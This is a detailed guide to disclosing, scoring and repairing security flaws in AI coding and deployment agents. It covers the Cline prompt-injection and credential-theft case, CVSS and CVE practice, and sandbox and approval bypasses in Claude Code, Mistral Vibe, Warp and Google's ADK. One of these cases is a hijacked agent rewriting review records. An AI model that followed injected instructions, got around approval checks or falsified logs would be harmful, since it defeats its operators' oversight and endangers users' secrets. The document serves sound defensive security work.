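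Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It acknowledges that collecting flaw information in one place could attract attackers, and that small developers may struggle to process machine-readable reports. Keeping no central copy reduces the risk of theft from the tool, but a recipient can still leak its copy.

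### The reports to Cline

Cline says its coding agent has more than five million installations. Private reports to the company went unanswered well before Khan's. *Cline*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a report sent on 29 May 2025 through the project's private GitHub channel. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent send a user's secrets to an outsider without approval. After 35 days without activity, someone opened a public GitHub issue complaining that nobody was looking at security reports. It was closed the same day, but no discussion of a fix followed. The blog published its findings more than 90 days after the report, with the flaw still open.

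Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) describes a similar sequence of events. Mindgard reported four flaws in Cline on 27 August 2025. One was that Cline relied on the model to decide whether a command needed the user's approval, and a file in an untrusted project could influence that decision. Mindgard sent three emails in September and October and got no response. On 28 October, it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cline, and the company's vice-president of engineering replied the next day. The flaws seemed to be fixed when Mindgard tested them again on 31 October. It sent the vice-president three more emails, heard nothing, and published on 18 November.

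On 21 December, Cline added the AI workflow that Khan later tested in his mirror. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed. The issue-sorting agent could run commands and read the project's code but not change it. But its job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published nightly test releases. Code running in the first job could plant files that the second would load, and so gain access to the publishing credentials. Khan adds that these credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the two extension marketplaces issued them to a publisher rather than for a single product. On npm, a public registry of software packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary releases of its command-line tool.

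Khan was right to start with Cline, because Cline had opened the agent to strangers and let it run commands, and it could break the chain by removing one workflow. The chain also involved Anthropic, which supplied the model and the component that ran it; GitHub, which designed the cache; and the marketplaces, which designed the credentials.

He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private form and by email to the contact on Cline's trust page. On 8 January he wrote to a Cline developer, after another researcher had asked on his behalf in the project's Discord chat. On 18 January he sent the chief executive a message on X. On 7 February he emailed the company again and received only a ticket number. He published on 9 February, 39 days after his report.

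Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication and began replacing its credentials, according to Rizwan. Somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the marketplaces. Khan forwarded the claim. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every credential and found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything.

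At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but whoever held the token could have published malware just as easily. Rizwan considers the effect on users low and reports that Cline's editor extensions were not compromised.

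Cline admitted to Khan that its response time was "unacceptable" and that it should have investigated his later warning more carefully. Rizwan promised a formal disclosure process with response targets and active monitoring of both reporting channels. Cline now has a public *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that invites reports.

### Whether publication caused the attack

Someone exploited Cline's credentials eight days after Khan published the flaw, but the attack seems to have begun before publication, so the publication may not be to blame.

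In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue designed to steer Cline's agent. Khan had noticed unusual failures in the nightly release jobs and described them in his 9 February post, before Bargury investigated, so the two pieces of evidence are largely independent.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | What it suggests |
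|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Khan's test issues are visible in his public mirror | A stranger could copy his method |
| 28 January (UTC) | An unknown account opens an attack issue in Cline's real repository | Someone tried the attack 12 days before publication |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way typical of a cache-attack tool that Khan had released | The attack had probably reached the release process |
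| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes | Readers of the post had very little time to use this route |
| 10 February | An anonymous person claims to hold working credentials | Someone had probably stolen them already |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the unauthorised release | The npm token still worked |

A reader of Khan's post would have had to act extremely fast. For the attack to work, the agent had to run an outsider's code, and then the nightly job, which started at about 2 a.m. UTC, had to load the planted files. Cline says it also removed the cache from its publishing jobs on 9 February. There is a slight chance that somebody succeeded in time, but the theft probably happened earlier.

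Bargury concludes with "high confidence" that the attacker copied Khan's tests. The title of the attack issue closely resembled titles in Khan's mirror, and Khan confirmed to him that "my test repo was public until recently". This is good evidence of copying, although published research had already described the same type of misconfiguration. The rest of the case is less certain. The attacker had deleted the files the issue relied on, and Bargury could not recover them. He infers that the same person later published the release, but has no direct proof.

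He also thinks this person was probably a bug hunter, because the release did little harm and the same account had tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. He may be right, but putting unrequested software on other people's computers goes well beyond research.

Publication may have affected when the attacker acted. Whoever held the token could have read on 9 February that the flaw was public and decided to use the token before Cline revoked it, or to show that Cline had failed to revoke it. No evidence settles this. But publication clearly did get the workflow removed, which 39 days of private messages had failed to do.

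Cline could have prevented the release by acting on the January report before the 28th, or by revoking the right token in February. Khan's public mirror probably contributed too, because it let anyone on GitHub see his tests, although it kept them off Cline's systems. A finder should keep a test repository private until publication.

### How other vendors responded

Wu and colleagues reported their email flaws to 67 vendors.

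| Type of vendor | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are public reference numbers for individual vulnerabilities. The 16 vulnerabilities were still unfixed when the team published its results, so it withheld the identifiers, the vendors' names and the attack text.

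Only 29% of the application makers acknowledged the risk, while the developers of all four frameworks did. Four frameworks are too few to show that framework developers respond better in general. The other 45 vendors may not have ignored the team, which describes its remaining reports as under review or being fixed. The study gives no response times. Still, a finder who contacts many makers of AI applications should plan, before sending the first report, for most of them not to confirm the problem promptly.

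### A recommended escalation schedule for finders

The schedule below is a recommendation based on these cases. It starts on the day of the private report and applies when there is no sign of an attack.

| Day | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Send the full report through the private channel, with the date on which you intend to publish. Send a short email to the security address to say that a report is waiting. |
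| 7 | If no person has replied, ask again and try a second private route, such as a named maintainer. |
| 14 | Ask for a security contact in public, without details of the flaw. Send the report to a coordinator. |
| 21 | With the coordinator's help if possible, tell the companies most at risk how to protect themselves. |
| 23 | Tell the maintainers that you will publish in a week, and attach a draft. |
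| 30 | Publish if the project's policy allows it, or wait for the date agreed with the coordinator. |

Early messages should be polite, because CERT/CC finds that silence often means people's priorities have shifted, not that they are avoiding the finder. CERT/CC also recommends warning the vendor before publication, which gives the vendor time to prepare and can expose misunderstandings about the flaw.

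It is reasonable to involve other people after two weeks without a reply. RCE Security explains in its *Disclosure Policy* that in 95% of its past cases, a vendor that had not replied within 14 days probably never would. This is one company's experience, and it doesn't say how many cases it counted. The Cline case also supports acting at about that time, because the first known attack came 27 days after Khan's report. Under this schedule, he would have contacted a coordinator and asked publicly for a contact on 15 January, 13 days before the attack. Cline might have ignored those messages too, but it had reacted within a day to both earlier public appeals, though one led to no fix.

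A coordinator that takes the case on day 14 may plan to publish around day 59. The assistant's model policy lets a finder publish sooner, after 30 days of silence, so the finder and the coordinator need to agree on one date.

If a maintainer replies, the finder should stop escalating and agree on regular updates. If the maintainer then goes quiet, as Cline's vice-president did with Mindgard, the finder can resume escalating at the next step instead of starting again.

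If there are signs of an attack, the finder can skip most of the schedule and should tell the maintainers and a coordinator the same day, through every private route available. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, sets a target of seven days for a patch or mitigation when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Khan could watch for signs of an attack because Cline's release jobs were public, and other finders should do the same where they can.

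### A recommended intake routine for maintainers

This routine is also a recommendation, meant for a project with a few part-time maintainers. It uses the time limits in the assistant's model policy.

1. *Test the channel before anyone needs it.* At least two maintainers should watch the repository for security alerts and turn on email notifications. Someone should then send a harmless test report from an outside account, and an email to the security address, to check that both maintainers see them. They should repeat the test whenever a maintainer leaves.

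2. *Have a person reply within three working days.* GitHub advises acknowledging a report even if nobody has time to investigate it yet. An automatic ticket number is not enough, because it doesn't tell the finder that anyone has read the report. The reply should name the maintainer responsible and ask who else knows about the flaw, and when the finder plans to publish.

3. *Decide the same day whether to switch something off.* The maintainers don't need to understand every detail first. If a report plausibly claims that strangers can reach a publishing credential through an optional AI workflow, they can disable the workflow and investigate afterwards. Cline lost very little by removing its workflow, and could have done so on 1 January.

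4. *Give a decision within 14 days.* A new report on GitHub has the status "Triage". The maintainers can accept it as a draft advisory, which doesn't make it public, ask the finder questions, or close it, as GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* explains. If they close it, they should say why. They can discuss the report in confidential comments that the finder cannot see, but anyone who later gains write access to the repository will be able to read them.

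5. *Pass on what belongs to someone else.* If the fault is in a plugin or a company's settings, the maintainers should tell the finder whom to contact, or offer to forward the report. They should get the finder's agreement before sharing the details.

6. *Update the finder every 14 days.* A short message that nothing has changed is better than silence, because the finder may otherwise assume that nobody is working on the flaw and start to escalate.

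7. *Treat each new warning as a new report.* When Khan forwarded the claim about working credentials, Cline relied on the replacement it thought it had completed. One maintainer should check such a claim from the beginning, preferably someone who did not do the original work, and should test the old credential itself instead of trusting a list.

A notice from CERT/CC should go through the same routine. CERT/CC asks vendors to log in to VINCE, its online system for handling cases, and check whether the report is accurate. Maintainers who need more than the usual 45 days should say so early, since CERT/CC is willing to negotiate the date.

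## Rating severity and assigning identifiers

Once the deployment assistant's maintainers have confirmed the sample report, they must decide how urgent the repair is. They must also tell companies that will never see the report how dangerous the flaw is, and get an identifier that distinguishes it from others in the same software.

### What makes a flaw severe

A maintainer can roughly rate a flaw's severity by asking what the agent may change, who can supply the input and whether a person has to act.

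| Question | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent change? | Drafts or a test server | Login checks, published releases or machinery |
| Who can supply the input? | A few employees | Anyone who can open a customer account |
| Must a person act? | An employee must open the ticket and click a button | The agent reads every ticket automatically |

The maintainers should rate the flaw by the worst change it allows, which may be much worse than the one the finder made. The finder raised an upload limit by only one megabyte because the project's policy asks for a harmless demonstration.

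Cline's flaw ranks high on all three questions, because any GitHub user could steer an automatic agent towards the company's publishing credentials.

Companies give the server token different permissions, but the project has to publish one rating for all of them. It should base that rating on the token its installation instructions recommend, and tell companies with more powerful tokens that their risk is higher.

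### Scoring the deployment assistant

Most advisories rate severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that helps security incident response teams, owns the system and publishes its specification. In version 3.1, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

A base score depends on eight choices, which the scorer records in a string called a vector. A reasonable vector for the assistant is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N.

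| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network | The attacker submits a ticket over the internet |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low | A few tickets are enough |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None | Anyone can open a customer account |
| User Interaction (UI) | None | The assistant reads tickets without an employee's help |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | The approval queue already controls changes to the servers |
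| Confidentiality (C) | None | The change itself reveals no data |
| Integrity (I) | High | The attacker can alter any setting the token permits |
| Availability (A) | None | The finder did not show that the change could stop the service |

Each value has a numerical weight. When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

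The sum is about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, a High rating.

Several of these values depend on facts about the company or the token. If the company opens accounts only for customers it has vetted, Privileges Required should be Low, and the score falls to 6.5. Scope is Changed when a flaw in one component harms something that a separate authority controls. The servers check the token themselves, so a scorer could call them a separate authority and reach 8.6. Rating only the upload limit would be a mistake, because Integrity would then be Low and the score would fall to 5.3.

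The finder also noted that the same code handles login settings, but didn't test them. The maintainers can test them on their own copy. If an attacker can switch off a login check and read customers' data, Confidentiality should be High, which raises the score to 9.1.

Since one flaw can plausibly score from 6.5 to 9.1, the maintainers should publish the vector and their reasons with the score. This also makes mistakes easier to correct. *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records an OpenClaw flaw that let users approve commands when they had permission to write messages but not to give approvals. The security company VulnCheck first scored it as needing no privileges and exposing confidential data. A day later it changed Privileges Required to Low and Confidentiality to None, which lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.1. The privileges change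 was clearly right, because the attacker needed an account with write permission.

### Whether an unreliable model makes an attack complex

The test ticket changed the server in 13 of 20 attempts. Somebody could argue that the model's unreliability makes Attack Complexity High, which would lower the score to 5.9.

The definition of High, as reproduced in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*, gives this argument some support. It covers attacks that depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control and that the attacker cannot accomplish "at will". The specification's examples include repeated attempts to win a race condition, where an attack works only if two events happen in the right order. A model's varying responses are similar because the attacker cannot choose which one comes next.

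But the definition also requires a measurable amount of effort before the attacker can expect to succeed. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 65% success rate needs about one and a half tickets on average. That is hardly any effort, so Low is the better choice here. High would suit a flaw that works once in several hundred attempts at a company that limits tickets, or one that requires the attacker to learn a company's private settings first. The specification sets no success rate at which Low becomes High, so maintainers have to use judgement.

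User Interaction is Required when somebody other than the attacker must take part. If an employee has to ask the assistant to read each ticket, the score falls to 6.5. A different flaw, in which the approval screen hides a change and an employee approves it, would also be rated Required. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that attacks on two of the coding agents started automatically, but the attack on GitHub's Copilot worked only after the victim assigned Copilot the attacker's issue.

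| Facts | Attack Complexity | User Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads tickets automatically, and a few attempts are enough | Low | None | 7.5 |
| An employee starts the assistant, and a few attempts are enough | Low | Required | 6.5 |
| The assistant reads tickets automatically, but the attack takes substantial effort | High | None | 5.9 |
| An employee starts the assistant, and the attack takes substantial effort | High | Required | 5.3 |

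The sample report supports a score of 7.5. To justify 5.3, a maintainer would need both evidence that an employee had to act and a reason to consider a handful of tickets substantial effort.

An optional setting should not lower the score by itself. Under FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1, if an attack needs a particular configuration, the scorer assumes the software is configured that way, provided the configuration is reasonable. Deliberately disabling a security feature is unreasonable. If the assistant's flaw appeared only when a company used an optional ticket-sorting feature, the maintainers would score it as if the feature were on. They would not base the score on an installation whose operator had turned off approval.

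### What CVSS 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 lets a scorer record several of these distinctions separately. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists its metrics, including a new one called Attack Requirements, which covers conditions in the target that an attack depends on. A model's unreliability fits more naturally there than under Attack Complexity. User Interaction can now be Passive, as when an employee opens a ticket during routine work, or Active, as when she approves a change that is described incorrectly on the screen.

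Scope no longer exists, so scorers instead rate the effects on the vulnerable system and on subsequent systems, meaning other systems the flaw lets an attacker harm. For the deployment assistant, they can rate the harness and the production servers separately without having to argue about which authority controls the servers.

A flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows how the new values work. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox protected one settings file but left a second unprotected if it did not yet exist. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file, and the file's instructions would run outside the sandbox when the user restarted Claude Code. The score counts the missing file as an attack requirement and the restart as passive interaction.

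A base score in either version omits much of what a company needs to know. An unapproved change to a website and one to a factory machine can both have High integrity impact, although only the second could injure someone. The score also does not reflect how hard a change is to reverse, even if it destroys the only copy of a backup. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists Safety and Recovery among six supplemental metrics. Safety records possible injury, and Recovery records whether a system recovers by itself, needs a person's help or cannot be restored. However, supplemental metrics do not alter the score under FIRST's version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

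Maintainers should describe in words a change's physical effects, whether it can be reversed, and whether it would be hard to notice. In the sample report, for example, the assistant raised no alert.

### Other ways to rate AI flaws

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a simpler scale with named levels instead of numbers. The deployment assistant's flaw would probably be Critical on this scale, or Important if an employee had to click something. CVSS 3.1 rates the two cases one level lower, at High and Medium respectively.

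Microsoft also rates a poisoned model, one that an attacker has tampered with during training, as Critical if its decisions affect other users and Low if they affect only the attacker. This rule is sensible for agents too. But Microsoft's rating for prompt injection doesn't depend on which privileged action the attacker can take, so an altered upload limit and a disabled login check could receive the same rating. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, but its table doesn't specify a weight for it.

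OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a scoring system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the latest version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with an agent risk score, a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations. The resulting score reflects what an agent can do in a particular environment.

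AIVSS scores could help the companies that run the assistant, because they know how much access their tokens give and what other defences they have. OWASP intends the scores to be used in deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. They are less useful to the project, which has to publish one rating for many environments. AIVSS also starts from a CVSS score, so any disagreement about attack complexity or user interaction carries over. It was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and a small project has little reason to adopt it yet.

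Anthropic proposed a separate severity scale for jailbreaks on 30 June 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the company modelled it on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale may help companies compare jailbreaks, but the assistant's maintainers need to rate a failed approval step.

### Who assigns a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is not a severity rating, and even a minor vulnerability can have one.

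Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. They include software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers, coordinators and bug bounty providers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require each CNA to work within a defined scope. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. A small project that isn't a CNA can request an identifier from GitHub if it publishes its advisories there. GitHub assigned the identifier for the Claude Code settings flaw.

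The next step depends on whether the flaw is public:

- *Public flaw.* If the CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
- *Private flaw that the CNA rejects.* If the CNA decides there is no vulnerability, the person who asked must use the CVE Program's dispute procedure.
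- *Private flaw that the CNA accepts.* If the CNA agrees there is a vulnerability but won't assign an identifier, the person can ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

A CNA should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects the flaw to become public. It should also disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires other people to act or assess their risk. In these rules, "should" marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, so suppliers have some discretion. The lack of a fix is no reason to withhold an identifier, and a CNA that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign one.

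Products with the same vulnerable code share one identifier. If the deployment assistant had two bypasses that its maintainers could fix independently, each should have its own identifier.

### Hosted services, defaults and model behaviour

CVE Numbering Authorities must not refuse an identifier solely because a flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. They should not assign one for a product that has never been publicly available, so a flaw in a company's private internal agent would not qualify. A flaw in a public hosted service can qualify even if the supplier has already fixed it. The case for assigning one is strongest when customers must act, such as by replacing a stolen token or checking for unauthorised changes.

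CNAs should treat an unsafe default as a vulnerability if its behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, or if it allows direct exploitation. They may make an exception if the default is consistently documented and widely known. If the assistant came with approval switched off and only one page of the manual mentioned it, that default should receive an identifier, but a well-documented change by an authorised operator should not.

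OpenClaw's default of running commands on the host without an approval prompt is harder to judge. The project documents it as intentional, which favours the exception. But if the conflicting statement on its trust page was current at the same time, the documentation was inconsistent.

A CNA should look for a security impact when assessing model behaviour. A model that proposes a dangerous change and then waits for approval has not caused one. Getting an attack past an inherently imperfect filter should not normally qualify for an identifier either, unless the filtering technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw.

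The harness can receive an identifier when it gives the model too much control. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) describes OpenClaude, an agent that let the model request to run commands outside its sandbox. The default settings allowed this, so injected instructions could cause any command to run on the user's computer. The project's threat model already treated the model as untrusted. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48721* concerns Warp, a programming tool whose default agent profile used a list to identify commands that needed confirmation. Warp checked commands against this list before converting them to a standard form, so some listed commands could run without confirmation.

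Both identifiers belong to the software around the model. This follows the CVE Program's rule that when an underlying product can be used securely, each vulnerable implementation receives its own identifier. A harness can use an unreliable model safely by enforcing approval, so an identifier for the assistant's flaw should name the assistant rather than the model.

### Two flaws in Mistral Vibe

Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the AI company Mistral, could run code without the user's approval even when automatic approval was not enabled. Mindgard's *Mistral Vibe CLI Python Tools Code Execution* describes tools stored in a project's folder that ran as soon as a user opened the project in Vibe. Mindgard reported the flaw to Mistral on 12 December 2025.

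NVD's *CVE-2026-67623 Detail* describes another flaw, which affected Vibe versions before 2.23.3. Vibe ran a routine command to check a project's state, and a malicious project's settings could make that command start others. Once a user ran Vibe in such a project, an attacker could run commands with all of the user's rights.

The model did not have to propose anything in either case. An approval step that examines only the model's requests will miss code that the harness loads or runs on its own. Maintainers should test their guardrails against these routine actions too, since users are unlikely to care which part of the software ran an unwanted command.

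Lutra Security's copy of the record (2026) lists VulnCheck, not Mistral, as the organisation that assigned the identifier. VulnCheck reserved it on 29 July and published the record on 5 August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 8.8 under CVSS 3.x and 8.6 under CVSS 4.0. The CVSS 4.0 vector marks user interaction as Active because the victim has to run Vibe inside the malicious project.

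### Paid reports without advisories

The security researcher Aonan Guan complains that AI companies have paid for reports of serious flaws without warning users. With help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he found that comments and titles on GitHub could hijack three agents and make them reveal credentials. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

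All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek.

| Company | Reward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and added some mitigations |
| Google | $1,337 | Added instructions to the model's system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Called the flaw a known architectural limitation |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, so users of older versions had no official warning.

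Guan also thinks the repairs were too narrow. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of giving the agent only the tools it needed to review code. He says an altered attack should still work, although he did not attempt a full bypass. Google's new instructions left the agent's tools unchanged. If he is right, an advisory would have been even more useful, because users could have learned from it to keep credentials away from these agents while the risk remained.

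GitHub's response has some merit if the company had no safe version of its agent to recommend, but users could still have removed secrets or limited who could trigger the agent. Under the CVE Program's current rules, a flaw that requires users to act or assess their risk should be public and have an identifier, even if no fix exists. These rules took effect after Guan's disclosure, so they are a fair measure of good practice but don't show that any company broke a rule.

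Guan has made a similar complaint about Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to let the agent connect only to approved addresses. He found that the sandbox's filter and the operating system could read the same address differently, which could let the agent connect to an unapproved server. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, he objects that Anthropic gave the flaw no identifier and left it out of the release notes.

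Anthropic replied that its own team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it. It put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and released it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. The dates explain that decision, but not why Anthropic gave users no notice. People who had been running older versions needed to know that the sandbox might have failed, whoever found the flaw first. A change in a public repository is a poor substitute for an advisory because few users read such changes.

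An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did receive an identifier, CVE-2025-66479. A setting meant to block all network traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic assigned the identifier to the underlying library, and Guan says Claude Code users had "no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". Using one identifier for the shared code is consistent with the CVE Program's current rules, but they also recommend that a product's advisory cite the identifier of any vulnerable library in the product. An advisory for Claude Code that did this would have addressed most of Guan's objection.

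The low scores may also have made the flaw easy to overlook. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* lists a score of 2.3 under CVSS 3.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists 1.8 under version 4.0. The version 3.1 vector specifies that the attacker needs high privileges and can expose only a little confidential data. Those values may suit the library on its own, but an outsider who hijacks a coding agent may need no account and may reach valuable secrets. Changing the vector to no privileges required and High confidentiality impact raises the score to 6.2.

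GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* shows that a Claude Code settings flaw reported through HackerOne received an advisory and an identifier, and that the researcher who found it was publicly credited. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix, and Anthropic advised those who update manually to install the latest version.

Guan's complaint is therefore justified for the cases he describes, but it doesn't apply to everything Anthropic does. A finder can ask the supplier for an identifier before publishing. If the supplier refuses and the flaw becomes public, the finder can take the request to a Root, which must then decide whether there is a vulnerability. A bounty payment alone doesn't prove that there is one, and the finder should check that the bounty's terms don't prevent them from requesting an identifier.

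## Containing the flaw and checking the fix

After the deployment assistant's maintainers confirm the sample report, the repair may still take weeks, so the first job is to stop the flaw from causing changes in the meantime. The project can't reach the companies' servers, so most steps need work from both the project and the companies. During the embargo, only companies that the maintainers have told in confidence can do their part.

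| Step | The project | A company that runs the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch off the exposed path | Explain how to stop automatic changes | Stop the production servers from accepting the assistant's token |
| 2. Preserve logs | List the records worth saving | Copy tickets, approval records and logs to separate storage |
| 3. Revoke credentials | List the secrets that the assistant can read | Replace the server token and those secrets |
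| 4. Look for earlier misuse | Find the release that introduced the flaw, and describe what misuse looks like in the logs | Search back to the day it installed that release |
| 5. Repair the guardrail | Correct the harness | Reduce what the new token permits |
| 6. Test the repair | Follow a written retest plan | Try the new version on a spare server |
| 7. Restore service | Release the repaired version | Allow automatic changes to a few low-risk settings first |

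Different people can do the first three steps at the same time, within hours. But nobody should reinstall a server or clear the approval queue until someone has copied the records.

### Switching off the automation first

When a credible report arrives, the maintainers don't know how many ways there are to bypass the approval step, or whether anyone has used them. Switching off the automation blocks them all, including those nobody has found. It is also easy to reverse, while an attacker's change may be hard to undo. Google deleted vulnerable agent workflows from the repository of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026).

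Suspending the assistant mostly adds labour and delay. If it makes 20 changes a day and an employee needs ten minutes to make each one by hand, a five-day week without it adds about 17 hours of work. That is reasonable if it keeps strangers away from the login checks. The decision is harder if the assistant keeps something running, for example by adding server capacity when demand rises. If an agent controls a machine, stopping it halfway through a movement could hurt someone, so the operator should bring the machine to a safe state first.

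The switch should be outside the faulty software, because a harness setting that holds every change may depend on the same code that just failed to hold one. If the servers reject the token, the harness cannot use it to change them. The assistant can still read tickets and draft proposals, and employees can carry out the good ones themselves.

### Looking for earlier misuse

The company should keep its copies of the logs where no one can alter them using the assistant's credentials, because an agent with write access can falsify the record. Lisichkin (2026) demonstrated this in *I'll Just Call You* on a test copy of the ADK set-up. He used permissions that a hijacked agent exposed to rewrite a reviewer's comment and add an approval, so the record showed a review that never happened.

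Each company that uses the deployment assistant should search its harness log for approvals without an employee's name, the sign that the finder reported, going back to the day it installed the first faulty release. It should also compare the log with the servers' own change records, in case a change reached production that the harness did not log.

A company should replace every secret the assistant could read, even if it finds no signs of theft, because theft may leave no trace. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, recovered secrets from an Anthropic agent through a channel that he says left no logs, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. The company should also inspect or clear the assistant's memory, where malicious instructions may remain.

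### Five kinds of repair

The maintainers can change what the model reads, what the harness accepts or what the token allows.

| Repair | For the deployment assistant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Tell the model never to treat a ticket as approval | The model may not obey |
| Filter inputs | Reject tickets that imitate an approval record | An attacker can reword the ticket, and the filter may block honest customers |
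| Enforce approval in code | Accept approvals only from the approval screen's own records | Another route may skip the check, or the change may alter after approval |
| Narrow permissions | Let the token change upload limits but not login settings | An attacker can still misuse the permissions that remain |
| Separate workflows | Let one process read tickets and another apply approved changes | The first process may be able to steer the second |

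Prompt changes and filters, which The Next Web lists among the usual mitigations for prompt injection, are quick to make and useful for a day or two while a programmer writes something better. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, call system prompts "soft constraints" because injected text can override them, later editing can weaken them, and a model update can change their effect. Lisichkin's work on ADK shows that an attacker can also exploit a prompt's instructions. The agent's prompt told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. The model at first ignored his injected instructions, but followed them once he presented them as part of those guidelines.

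A rule in the prompt influences the model's output, but so does the attacker's ticket. To rely on the rule, the maintainers would need to know how the model responds to every possible ticket, and check again after each update. If the harness enforces the rule instead, they can read its code to see whether the worst possible request gets through, whichever model the company uses.

A check outside the model can still be badly written. Saboo and Dong's demonstration code blocks a refund command unless the order's price appears somewhere in the command's text. A production version should compare the refund itself with the order record. An approval check can also protect the wrong content. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub workflows. The tool was meant to exclude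 text written after a maintainer's authorisation, but it set the cut-off at the time of a less privileged user's later action. Text written in between could therefore reach a run with write access.

The assistant's maintainers can prevent a similar mistake by storing a fingerprint of the exact change that the employee approved. The function that applies changes would calculate the fingerprint of the change it receives and reject the change if the two fingerprints don't match.

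A digital signature would let the servers check approval too. In Saboo and Dong's design, each agent signs its database changes with its own key, and the database verifies the signature before accepting them. This identifies the agent responsible, but a hijacked agent would still sign harmful changes. For the deployment assistant, the approval screen should sign each approved change with a key that the model and the harness cannot use. A server that accepts only signed changes would then refuse an unapproved one even if the harness had failed.

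Narrower permissions limit the damage if approval fails again, but choosing them takes care, because a permission can allow more than its name suggests. On GitHub, permission to write issues also lets an attacker edit or delete existing ones, as Lisichkin learned from another researcher's work. In the ADK repository, a maintainer still had to merge any malicious code, which is partly why Google declined to pay for Lisichkin's first report. He agrees that branch protection and human review prevented a compromise.

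Separating workflows is effective only if the less trusted one cannot start the other. ADK had a public-facing agent and a more powerful one reserved for maintainers. Each agent's permissions looked reasonable on their own, but the public agent posted comments from an account with maintainer status, so its comments could start the powerful agent.

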